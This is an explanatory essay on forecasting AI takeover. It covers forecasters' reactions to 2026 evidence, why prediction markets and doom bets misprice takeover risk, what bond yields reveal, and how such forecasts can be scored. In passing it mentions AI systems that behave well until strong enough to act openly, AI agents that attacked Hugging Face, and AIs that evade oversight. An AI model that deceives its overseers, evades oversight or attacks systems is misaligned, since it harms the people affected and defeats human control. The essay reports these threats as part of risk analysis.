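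Optimists point out that people averted many predicted disasters, such as the Y2K computer bug, by fixing problems as they appeared. The events of 2026 fit that pattern so far, but they are weaker evidence about an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to act openly, because there would be no visible failure to respond to before then. Christiano also fears that a pause will have greater downsides as models become more powerful and more attractive to steal. He wants developers to slow down now and improve their security so that they can stop later if necessary.

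### Who changed their forecasts

Several of the best-known forecasters of AI risk became more alarmed in November. Kokotajlo said that an "intelligence explosion", or extremely rapid AI progress driven by AI itself, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Cotra had earlier called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot in a post for Planned Obsolescence, and she now said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones collected such statements and found that the people most worried about a rogue superintelligence used to expect it in perhaps a decade and now speak of the next few years. Some more sceptical observers had also partly changed their minds.

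Few forecasters gave a probability of takeover both before and after seeing the new evidence. Christiano did, but his figures for the coming year are too loosely worded to show a clear increase. AI's performance in mathematics and computer science research and the reports from METR and Anthropic changed his view of how fast AI could advance. A forecaster who followed him should mainly expect AGI earlier and leave the chance that it ever leads to takeover roughly unchanged.

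Others had expected slower progress. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, whereas METR's range starts at 1.3. Thezvi changed his own estimate only slightly, because he had already made major changes and the report roughly matched what he expected. He argues that people inside the companies had been warning for some time that progress was fast, so anyone shocked by the report had given those warnings too little weight. It is consistent for a forecaster to change little on hearing what they had predicted, but that doesn't show that his earlier estimate was right.

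Kokotajlo, Christiano and Cotra all reacted to METR's findings, so treating their views as independent would overstate the evidence. They are interpreting largely the same data, most of which the public can't see. Cotra also works for METR and is married to Christiano. The agreement among all three shows that people who already took AI takeover seriously find the report important.

Sceptics had reasons not to change their forecasts. One critic of the intelligence explosion wrote that METR's report "is missing too much", and OpenAI's more modest results gave such critics competing figures. Cotra herself agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Mother Jones found that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most still think extreme dangers are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Readers also cannot tell from the public statements how many forecasters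 looked at the same evidence and kept their old forecasts, because people who have just become alarmed have more reason to announce it.

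## How prediction-market traders reason

People can say they have become more worried about AI without risking anything, but traders on a prediction market lose money or points if they are wrong. Forecasters therefore often trust market prices more than statements. But a trader who bets on an AI takeover and wins may be dead or unable to spend the winnings, so the price may not reflect how likely traders think a takeover is.

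### Why a price usually tracks probability

A YES contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of rain tomorrow values a YES contract at 40 cents. If it costs 30 cents, they buy it, and their purchases push the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% buys the opposite contract, NO, which costs 70 cents and pays $1 if the day stays dry. Traders stop when the price is close to their own estimate, so the price ends up as a rough average of their estimates, with more weight on those who stake more.

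A contract on tomorrow's rain is an easy case because it pays out within a day. A distant deadline makes the price a less precise measure of what traders believe, since they could earn interest on their money elsewhere. Suppose everyone agrees that an ordinary event has a 5% chance of happening within four years, and everyone can lend money at 5% a year, which turns $1 into $1.22 by the deadline. A YES share, which pays $1 if the event happens, is then worth buying only below 4.1 cents, and a NO share is worth buying only if YES costs more than 21.8 cents. The price could therefore stay at 15 cents for years even though every trader thinks the probability is 5%.

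### When the winners cannot collect

Now suppose that the contract pays $1 if AI takes over within *T* years, and that money is worthless after a takeover. If YES costs *p*, NO costs 1 − *p*. A trader with that amount can buy NO and receive $1 at the deadline, or lend it at interest rate *r* and receive (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)^*T*. After a takeover both would be worthless, so the trader only has to compare them in the case where AI doesn't take over. NO is the better choice if

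1 > (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)^*T*, which means *p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*T*).

At 5% a year over four years, the limit is 1 − 1/1.2155 = 17.7%. The trader's own probability of a takeover doesn't affect it. Someone who gives takeover a 1% chance and someone who gives it 60% should both buy NO when YES costs 25 cents and stop once YES falls to 17.7 cents.

Nobody in this example has a reason to buy YES at any price, so 17.7% is only an upper limit. Below it, the price can stay wherever the last trade left it, and a quoted price of 3% or 15% is weak evidence of what traders believe.

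The ceiling depends on the deadline and on what traders can earn elsewhere.

| Yearly return elsewhere | Deadline in 1 year | Deadline in 4 years | Deadline in 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 7.6% | 37.8% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 17.7% | 69.0% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 51.8% | 98.7% |

A contract on takeover before 2050 could trade at 60%, and traders who earn 5% a year elsewhere would still have no reason to bet against it. The highest price at which this holds falls towards zero as the deadline approaches. A price could therefore fall from 17.7% with four years left to 4.8% with one year left, which would look like growing optimism, even if every trader had become more frightened.

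### What changes the result

A trader can make money on YES by selling it to someone else before any takeover. When a user of Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* asked why anyone would bet YES, another cited the belief that "the perceived probability will increase in the future". Suppose YES costs 10 cents, and a trader thinks there is a 60% chance that an alarming incident raises the price to 20 cents within a year and a 40% chance that it drops to 5. The expected resale price is 14 cents, so buying makes sense even to a trader who thinks takeover is impossible, and the price then depends on how alarmed people will become.

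Each of these buyers relies on selling to a later one, and the last buyer before the deadline has nobody to sell to. If all traders thought that far ahead, none would buy. Resale works best when people can see a takeover coming, because holders of YES can sell as the signs accumulate and spend the money while it still has value. It doesn't help if the takeover happens overnight.

Some people might also survive a takeover and still be able to use money. Suppose a trader gives takeover a 20% chance and thinks winners could collect and spend their winnings in a quarter of takeovers. Out of 100 cases, 80 have no takeover and 5 have a takeover after which winners can still spend their money. The trader can ignore the other 15, because no bet matters in those cases. Leaving interest aside, a YES share that pays $1 is worth 5/85 of a dollar, or about 5.9 cents, which is less than a third of the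 20 cents implied by the trader's probability.

Manifold's traders use a virtual currency called mana. According to AI Impacts, users can buy mana with real money and donate it to charities but cannot withdraw it. Traders who risk only mana have less reason to correct a wrong price, and may be happy to spend some to make a point. Correcting a price also ties up mana that they could use on Manifold's other questions. A skilled trader may earn far more than 5% on those, so a price of 50% on a four-year takeover contract could go uncorrected.

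Paying interest on stakes would bring prices down even if no trader changed their mind about AI. If a site paid 4% a year on money tied up in a contract and traders could earn 5% elsewhere, they would give up only about 1% a year, and the four-year ceiling would fall from 17.7% to 3.8%. Lending traders back their stakes at low interest would have a similar effect.

Many prices also come from only a few traders. On 19 April 2026, eight people had bet on Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, and OpenAI's probability was 24%. By 9 May, a ninth had joined and the probability was 48%, according to Manifold. The total amount traded had grown by only 50 mana, and the site offers new users 1,000 mana to start.

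### Prices and comments

The table gives prices for several of the events that people most often confuse with takeover. On Metaculus, users submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, so it isn't a market, but its forecast is useful for comparison.

| Event | Deadline | Price or forecast | People | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity (Manifold) | Before 2100 | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |
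| "Paperclipalypse" (Manifold) | 2150 | 7% | 77 | December 2025 |
| "Paperclipalypse" (Metaculus) | 2050 | 7–18% | 245 | October 2025 |
| AI kills over 5% of humans within three months (Manifold) | Before 2030 | 5% | 7 | March 2025 |
| A rogue AI causes a million deaths (Manifold) | Before 2030 | 3% | 8 | February 2026 |

The first price, 14%, comes from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that tracks one user's questions. That market has by far the most traders, but someone who buys NO at 86 cents and is right gains only 14 cents by 2100, or about 0.2% a year. Even if 14% is much too high, few people may be willing to wait that long to correct it.

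"Paperclipalypse" is one of five AI futures that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described. In it, AI systems that are hostile or indifferent to people cause human extinction or something similar. Metaculus showed probabilities for only the three leading outcomes, which totaled 74.5%. Paperclipalypse and "AI-Fizzle", in which AI disappoints, shared the other 25.5%. Neither could exceed the third-place outcome's 18.3%, so Paperclipalypse had to be between 7.2% and 18.3%.

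Neither site's probability for Paperclipalypse covers every AI takeover. The five futures also include "Singularia", in which AI systems rule as benevolent gods and give people everything they want. Manifold's traders give Singularia a 38% chance. People there might have no more control than under a hostile AI, and traders would have little use for their winnings either, because of the unlimited abundance.

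Manifold's moderators are supposed to decide the result of its version in 2150, based on their opinions. The version's creator thought Metaculus's date of 2050 might be too early for a correct answer, but that both dates were "too late for profit-seeking bets". Users have asked what happens if there are several gods and only some are benevolent, and whether a world war that stops AI development would count as a fizzle.

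On Metaculus, one forecaster half-jokingly advised others to enter the lowest probability they could for human extinction by 2100. If humanity survives, they collect the most points, and if it doesn't, nobody will care. Another user checked this reasoning and estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that Metaculus will still exist in 2100 and that a given forecaster will be alive and still care about the points. Even a slight wish to be accurate should therefore outweigh the incentive to enter a low number.

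Not many forecasters seem to have followed the advice, since Metaculus's estimate of near-extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 1.6% in June 2022 to 3.4% in September 2023. But if some did, they lowered the estimate, which might explain part of the gap between Metaculus and Samotsvety.

Forecasters have a better incentive on a question that assumes a catastrophe has happened, because the catastrophe could leave most people alive to collect their points. In March 2025, 384 Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance that, if a global catastrophe happened, AI would be the cause. The displayed range was 10% to 67%, so forecasters disagreed widely.

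Some traders treat the prices as opinion polls. *AI Doom Markets* lists questions Kendiukhov created on Manifold, including one about how AI would kill everyone and another about whether an AI that wiped out humanity would settle the relevant contracts correctly. A reader replied that traders on many of these questions can't benefit if YES turns out to be right, so the questions work as "mana-weighted polls". That is a fair description, though these polls give the most votes to people with the most mana, and each trader can see how the others have voted.

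Polls can give contradictory results that an active market would correct. At one point, extinction from any cause was priced lower on Manifold than extinction caused by AI, although the first includes the second. A trader blamed the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of finding a detailed story more likely than a general one. If the two prices were 3% and 5%, with the same deadline, someone could buy YES on any extinction for 3 cents and NO on AI extinction for 95 cents, and receive $1 if humanity survives. That is a profit of 2 cents on 98, or 0.3% a year over seven years, so few traders would bother.

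### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet about the end of the world with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected it. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Under the terms Caplan published, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky can spend the money before the deadline, and Caplan is repaid only if the world survives and he can use the money.

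The bet is about extinction. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, so he would win even after a takeover that left people alive. He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AGI to end the world, but not if someone merely builds and releases an AGI that ends it. If everything looks normal, the world counts as not ended, even if an AGI might be deceiving everyone.

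Yudkowsky's break-even probability depends on interest. Call the chance that the world ends *d*. He receives $100 now and expects to repay $200 × (1 − *d*). At zero interest the two are equal when *d* is 50%. At a real interest rate of 3%, $100 grows to $147 over thirteen years, so he breaks even when

$200 × (1 − *d*) = $147,

which makes *d* about 27%. At 5.5% the money doubles by itself, and he would break even with no chance of doom at all. Caplan made the same point when he called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

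Yudkowsky commented under the announcement of his bet with Caplan that it didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief. Caplan had won all his public bets and Yudkowsky had just lost two large ones, so Yudkowsky had jokingly asked to bet that the world would end, hoping their records would continue. The bet therefore doesn't show that he put the chance of doom by 2030 above 27%.

The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Someone who can borrow from a bank at 3% would owe $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and neither debt would matter if the world had ended, so the bank loan is better at any probability of doom. As with the NO contract, the pessimist's probability cancels out because doom affects both choices equally. The 27% therefore applies only to someone who can't borrow more cheaply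 elsewhere.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet in which Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation. Grilo thought the yearly risk of extinction was about one in ten million. Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom if it came.

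Grilo could have earned about 5% a year in shares, or 20% over the period, so he needed only a 60% chance of repayment to match that return. A reader replied that Colbourn had made a bad bet, because he could have borrowed €10,000 and paid back perhaps €15,000. Colbourn answered that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise. He bet mainly to show that he took the danger seriously, hoping others would too. Critics objected that bets made for publicity are worse evidence of what people believe.

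In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a smaller bet with Colbourn, $250 against $500 on the same day in 2030. Caplan would double his money in under four years, a return of at least 19% a year. A borrower who values money at 3% real interest would need about a 44% chance of doom to break even, compared with 27% for the 2017 bet. Caplan still thinks pessimists should find the later bet more attractive, given how fast AI has advanced.

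Optimists who pay upfront have to worry about being repaid. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that a borrower who becomes convinced the world is about to end has less reason to keep money aside. Colbourn could lock up enough to guarantee repayment, but then he would have less to spend before the deadline, which is the whole benefit of the bet to him. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a bet secured against his house wouldn't be enforceable. He had offered similar bets of up to $250,000 on X for nearly a year and found one taker, for about $30. If optimists were sure of repayment, they should have been eager to accept.

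Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and that anyone who took doom seriously would. The gain from borrowing is smaller than his argument suggests. Someone who gives doom a 20% chance within four years and borrows at 8% has an 80% chance of having to repay 36% more than they borrowed, which is an expected cost of about 2% a year. If doom doesn't come, they will be deep in debt. People who hope to prevent a takeover also want to have money if they succeed.

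### Contracts on smaller events

Another way around the payout problem is to bet on a smaller event that markets would survive. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which requires more than $100 million of damage during 2026, stood at 22% on 19 April that year. It pays out within months and both sides can spend their winnings, so interest hardly affects the price. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would leave the price alone only if they thought the probability was between 19% and 23%, whereas traders could hold any probability and still leave a four-year takeover contract at 10%. The 22% is still a rough estimate, because it comes from 23 traders using play money.

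The question's wording causes more trouble than the interest. The damage has to be quantifiable and directly attributable to an AI that acts in ways its developers didn't intend, evades oversight or does harm on its own. Human misuse and harm from a system that works as designed don't count. The agents that attacked Hugging Face three months later meet the condition on the AI's behavior, but somebody would also have to estimate the damage at more than $100 million. The question's background notes mention a chatbot's wrong answer that wiped $100 billion off a company's shares, but investors can cause a loss like that by selling after an embarrassing mistake, without anyone losing control of an AI.

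One trader thought an AI that caused enough damage to trigger the contract would probably also be able to install itself permanently on unsecured servers, which would make the contract a good warning sign of takeover. But a faulty trading program could lose $100 million in an afternoon and still be unable to survive being switched off. To turn the contract's price into a takeover forecast, a forecaster has to estimate how likely takeover is after such an incident and how likely it is without one, and no market provides either estimate.

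Question writers have also tried ladders, which are series of contracts with rising death tolls or later dates. The contracts on lower death tolls or earlier dates can pay out, and traders can extend the pattern to the events whose contracts can't. On Manifold's ladder of dates for a rogue AI that causes a million deaths, the prices add up to 3% before 2030, 36% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. These prices come from eight traders, who gave 11 percentage points to the years from 2050 to 2075 and 31 to the next twenty-five. The jump probably reflects a lack of trading more than a belief that the risk is greater after 2075.

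Using a ladder of death tolls to forecast AI disasters means assuming that they follow a curve, becoming rarer as they get larger. Steinhardt found such a curve for past catastrophes, but it gave an absurd result for extinction. AI could depart from the curve in the other direction, making extinction more likely than the curve implies. In a comment on Manifold's contract about the death of 5% of humanity, Yudkowsky pointed out that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. The contract can pay only if half a billion people die and Manifold keeps operating. He could therefore think that the contract was overpriced at 5% and that extinction was far more likely than that.

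Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* is cancelled if humanity is extinct, which avoids the problem that traders can't collect a payout after extinction. Traders then have a reason to care only about worlds in which they survive, and the question covers only those worlds. The market can show what people think might save them, but it doesn't estimate their chance of survival.

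The blog Strange Loop Canon describes products a bank might sell to a rich pessimist, including an "AI Collapse Linked Note" and a contract that charges regular premiums and pays out after a defined disaster. The bank could divide the risk into layers, with misuse at the bottom, biological attacks above it and the collapse of society at the top. The lower layers could work like ordinary disaster insurance. A buyer of the top layer would face the same problem as a holder of YES, because the bank that owes the payout may no longer exist.

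### What interest rates show

Government bonds have far more traders than any contract on Manifold, and they pay real money. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that bond prices already reflect a forecast about AI. If investors expected AI to kill everyone soon, they would see little point in saving. Fewer people would lend, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest. Interest rates would also rise if investors expected AI to make them very rich, because they would want to spend more now.

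The argument uses the Ramsey rule, a standard formula in economics:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), and *g* is the economy's growth rate. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, which includes the chance that they won't live to see it. *σ* measures how much they want to spread their spending evenly over time. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, then 2% growth gives an interest rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about 5 percentage points to *ρ*, and so to the interest rate.

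Thirty-year real rates in the United States stood at 1.6% at the end of 2022. Three economists built a model with a 2% yearly chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, rising to 4% from 2037. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would be misaligned and cause extinction, and that otherwise it would bring 30% growth. The model gave a thirty-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never came. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points. They concluded that either investors didn't expect such AI soon or the market was badly wrong.

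*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) has stronger evidence about growth than about extinction. It uses inflation-linked bonds and surveys from 89 countries to show that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates. No comparable data exist on extinction, and the paper's best substitute is evidence about individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education, and people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

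A takeover forecaster could learn a good deal from bond prices about when investors expect transformative AI, but almost nothing about whether they expect it to be misaligned. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100%, the interest rate in their model rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, prove a similar result for a broader model. They call extinction "doom" and an end to all material scarcity "bliss", and show that both affect asset prices identically because nobody needs a bond after either.

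They also tested how bonds react to news about AI. Around fifteen releases of major models in 2023 and 2024, yields on long-term US bonds fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least fifteen trading days. In a simple version of their model, this means that the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly probability of doom or bliss by 0.132 percentage points, lowered their expectations of growth, or did some of both. This is surprising because better models should make transformative AI seem closer. If doom or bliss explained the whole fall in yields, the fifteen releases together would have lowered the estimated yearly probability by about 2 percentage points, although some of the periods overlap. Investors would have had to start with a rather high estimate and lower it by that much during two years of rapid progress. Fifteen events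 is also a small sample, and other economic news can move yields by as much.

Real rates have risen since then. *US-Anleihen* (2026), on the German financial site aktiencheck.de, lists yields of 2.58% on five-year, 2.78% on ten-year and 3.19% on thirty-year inflation-linked US bonds for 23 November 2026. The thirty-year rate is about 1.6 points higher than at the end of 2022. In the model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raises real rates by 1.1 points compared with no chance, and a 45% chance raises them by about 3. One could infer that investors now expect AI much sooner.

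Other explanations fit at least as well. According to Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026), investors and analysts mainly blamed the rise in yields on heavy borrowing by governments and by technology companies, which had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August to pay for AI and other spending. AI can thus raise interest rates just through the borrowing needed to build data centres. In November the ten-year real yield rose by a quarter of a percentage point in four trading days, which an earlier aktiencheck.de article, also titled *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributed to expected rate increases by the Federal Reserve. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about how AI affects interest rates.

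Economists also dispute the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of faster growth on rates is unclear because "economic growth" covers different things. Maresca (2025) describes another way expectations of AI could raise rates. Households that expect wealth to matter more after AI arrives compete to accumulate it beforehand, which can raise rates well before any breakthrough, even if nobody fears extinction. Share prices are also hard to interpret, because hopes for aligned AI may raise them while fear of misaligned AI lowers them.

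Bond yields put a rough limit on how likely investors can think a catastrophe is. Suppose they shared Christiano's estimate of a 15% risk of losing control within three years, expected bonds to be worthless afterwards, and saw no further risk in the two years after that. This would add about 3.3 points to the yearly yield on five-year bonds. Since the actual yield was 2.58%, the yield without that risk would have to be about −0.7%. That is hard to believe of late 2026, with heavy borrowing and a central bank about to raise rates, although real yields were below zero as recently as 2022. Most of the money in the bond market probably belongs to people who put the risk well below 15%.

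Investors could all be wrong, and Chow and colleagues suggest two ways for a pessimist to profit if so. One is to bet that real rates will rise, for example by selling borrowed bonds and buying them back later at a lower price. Chow and colleagues estimated that $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone. But this bet pays only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to trade. If AI takes over suddenly, rates may never rise, and the pessimist, like the holder of a YES contract, would be right but have no profit to spend.

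The other way is to borrow. Someone who gives extinction within a year a 50% chance should be willing to borrow at any real rate below 100%, because they see a 50% chance of never having to repay. This works even if the market never corrects itself. But it would move interest rates only if pessimists could borrow enough to affect a market of many trillions of dollars. Lenders want income or collateral, which Colbourn found he couldn't easily offer even for a €10,000 loan.

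## Whether such forecasts can be checked

Forecasters normally settle disagreements by waiting for the outcome and scoring everyone's probabilities against it. This works poorly for takeover, because there will be only one outcome and a takeover may leave nobody to do the scoring. Bets and market prices can't settle the disagreement either if the winners couldn't collect.

### Grading one forecast

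The best-known measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it rains and 0.3² = 0.09 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

The score rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* should expect a penalty of

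*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

Suppose one person gives a takeover before 2030 a 1% chance and another gives it 20%.

| Forecast | Score if there is no takeover | Score if there is one | Expected score if the true chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.196 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.160 |

Suppose one person forecasts a 20% chance of a takeover by 2030 and another forecasts 1%. If 20% is right, the first person would score better over many such events. But there is only one event to score, and the second person has an 80% chance of scoring better on it. Reaching 2030 without a takeover would be only slightly more probable under the lower forecast, 99% against 80%. Someone who started out thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right should then be about 55% confident in the lower one.

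The formula also supports the half-joking advice on Metaculus to enter the lowest possible number. If nobody grades forecasts after a takeover, the first term disappears and the expected penalty is (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* is zero, even for a forecaster who is almost certain of takeover. A small chance of being graded after a takeover doesn't help much. If *q* is 20% and forecasts would still be graded after a quarter of takeovers, the best answer is 5.9%, the same as the value of a YES share to a trader with the same beliefs.

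### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

A forecaster could still ask people to trust a takeover estimate because of its reasoning, or because their other forecasts have been good. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that neither is enough. When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they commented that newer estimates are no more rigorous.

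They object to governments acting on forecasts of AI risk, which is a narrower target than the title might suggest. They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind if academics or companies forecast AI risk. But a government that restricts people, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't enough. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. They think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

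One way to justify a forecast is to extrapolate from a reference class of similar past cases. For car insurance, choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by only 20%, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI extinction as too unlike anything in the past for this method. In their view, extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents are no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems too strong, because the extinction of the megafauna is at least some evidence about what happens once a more capable agent has arrived. Their objection is fair for the earlier step of whether such an agent arrives, and choosing a different reference class does not avoid it.

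A forecast can also be deduced from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of huge ones. They use data from nuclear tests to help work out how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical process. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Some researchers predict AGI by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far shakier than the astronomers', and these predictions don't address loss of control.

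The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the probabilities of extinction given by a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. Participants' written reasons contained few quantitative models. One participant imagined an AI that accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it gives forecasters' hunches more authority than anyone else's.

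A good track record may not make up for the lack of an explanation. Having called several elections correctly wouldn't make someone's prediction of an alien landing believable, and skill at forecasting elections may be just as irrelevant to AI. Track records also barely reflect mistakes about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always reports the true probability, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. For the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, a common alternative. Someone who reported one-in-a-million risks as 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

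These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get luckier questions than the other. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either score. If every question were about an event with a chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough, since the cautious forecaster would expect ten events and only about five would happen. So it is possible to detect a habit of overestimating rare events. But this wouldn't show that the same person overestimates the chance of takeover, because nobody can find a thousand questions similar to that one.

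Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, both because of who becomes an AI researcher and because a high number can signal commitment in AI safety circles. They add that the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes anyone who put 0% on something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to pick a number near the top of their range. This last argument is weak because, as they concede in a footnote, the score rewards the mean of the range, which is the right number for a probability. And if a takeover ends all grading, nobody can impose the infinite penalty, which pushes answers down. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

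### What governments can still use

Governments have to make decisions about AI whether or not anyone can estimate the risk. Suppose an inspection scheme would cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of takeover by a tenth, and a government values avoiding a takeover at $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output. The scheme is worth its cost if

*p* × 10% × $100 trillion > $10 billion,

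which means that *p* is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the scheme without estimating *p* is still acting as if the chance were below 0.1%, or as if the scheme wouldn't work. Refusing to name a number hides the estimate from people who might want to challenge it.

A wide range of estimates can be enough for such a decision. Forecasters who say 1%, 5% and 20% should all support the scheme. The evidence also seems too weak to justify a forecast as extreme as 99% or one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the entire range might be too high, since none of its numbers comes from a tested method. Some forecasts are also low enough to change the decision. The superforecasters' median in 2022 for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01%, and a government that gave takeover the same probability would reject the scheme.

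Their strongest objection is that this kind of arithmetic can justify almost anything. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, a minuscule probability makes AI risk everyone's top priority, much as Pascal argued that even a tiny chance of hell is a reason to believe in God. Even without infinities, a 1% chance of billions of deaths would seem to support stopping AI development. The "tenth" in the example is also a guess. One reader of the essay pointed out that policymakers need to know what a policy would change, and that it isn't obvious what AI would look like without safety work, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

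Another reader thought the uncertainty should also make Narayanan and Kapoor less confident. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and they promised to defend this claim in a later essay. But if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what increases it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked whether policies should also work if the risk is high, which seems a reasonable second test.

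The critique shows that one number isn't enough to justify a burdensome restriction. A survey median of 10% can't justify a ban by itself, particularly when the respondents had often thought little about the subject. The critique is much weaker against the practice of working out how high the risk would have to be for a policy to make sense, then asking whether anyone has good reason to think it is higher or lower. Measures that impose little burden and make sense at almost any estimate of the risk, such as reporting rules for AI incidents, hardly need a forecast.

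Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which can build up a track record, but the milestones are hard to define. Metaculus once gave "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 a 96% chance, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but the question covered only graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Governments can also plan with scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is meant to help policymakers prepare for a future that the office considers highly uncertain. In a Financial Times column, the economist Tim Harford gives an example of what a numerical forecast can miss. Planners at a mainframe computer company had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but hadn't seriously considered that people might want it in laptops and game consoles.

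### How the 2022 forecasters have done so far

Some of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament already have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them. Four of these 38 concerned AI performance on difficult tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

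| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the Olympiad is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

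Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the AI results don't show that the experts were better forecasters in general. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, and there they were less accurate. They thought machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress fast. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, although the groups' medians did considerably better than individuals.

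The institute then compared people's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so people who had forecast the past three years well were not clearly more or less worried about 2100. This weakens one argument for the lower estimates, which is that the participants who best predicted other people's answers were less worried about AI. But the test was small and indirect, with 38 questions on subjects from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, and it could easily have missed a real link.

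Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was probably greatly underestimating progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November, adds another case. That summer, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, during the year.

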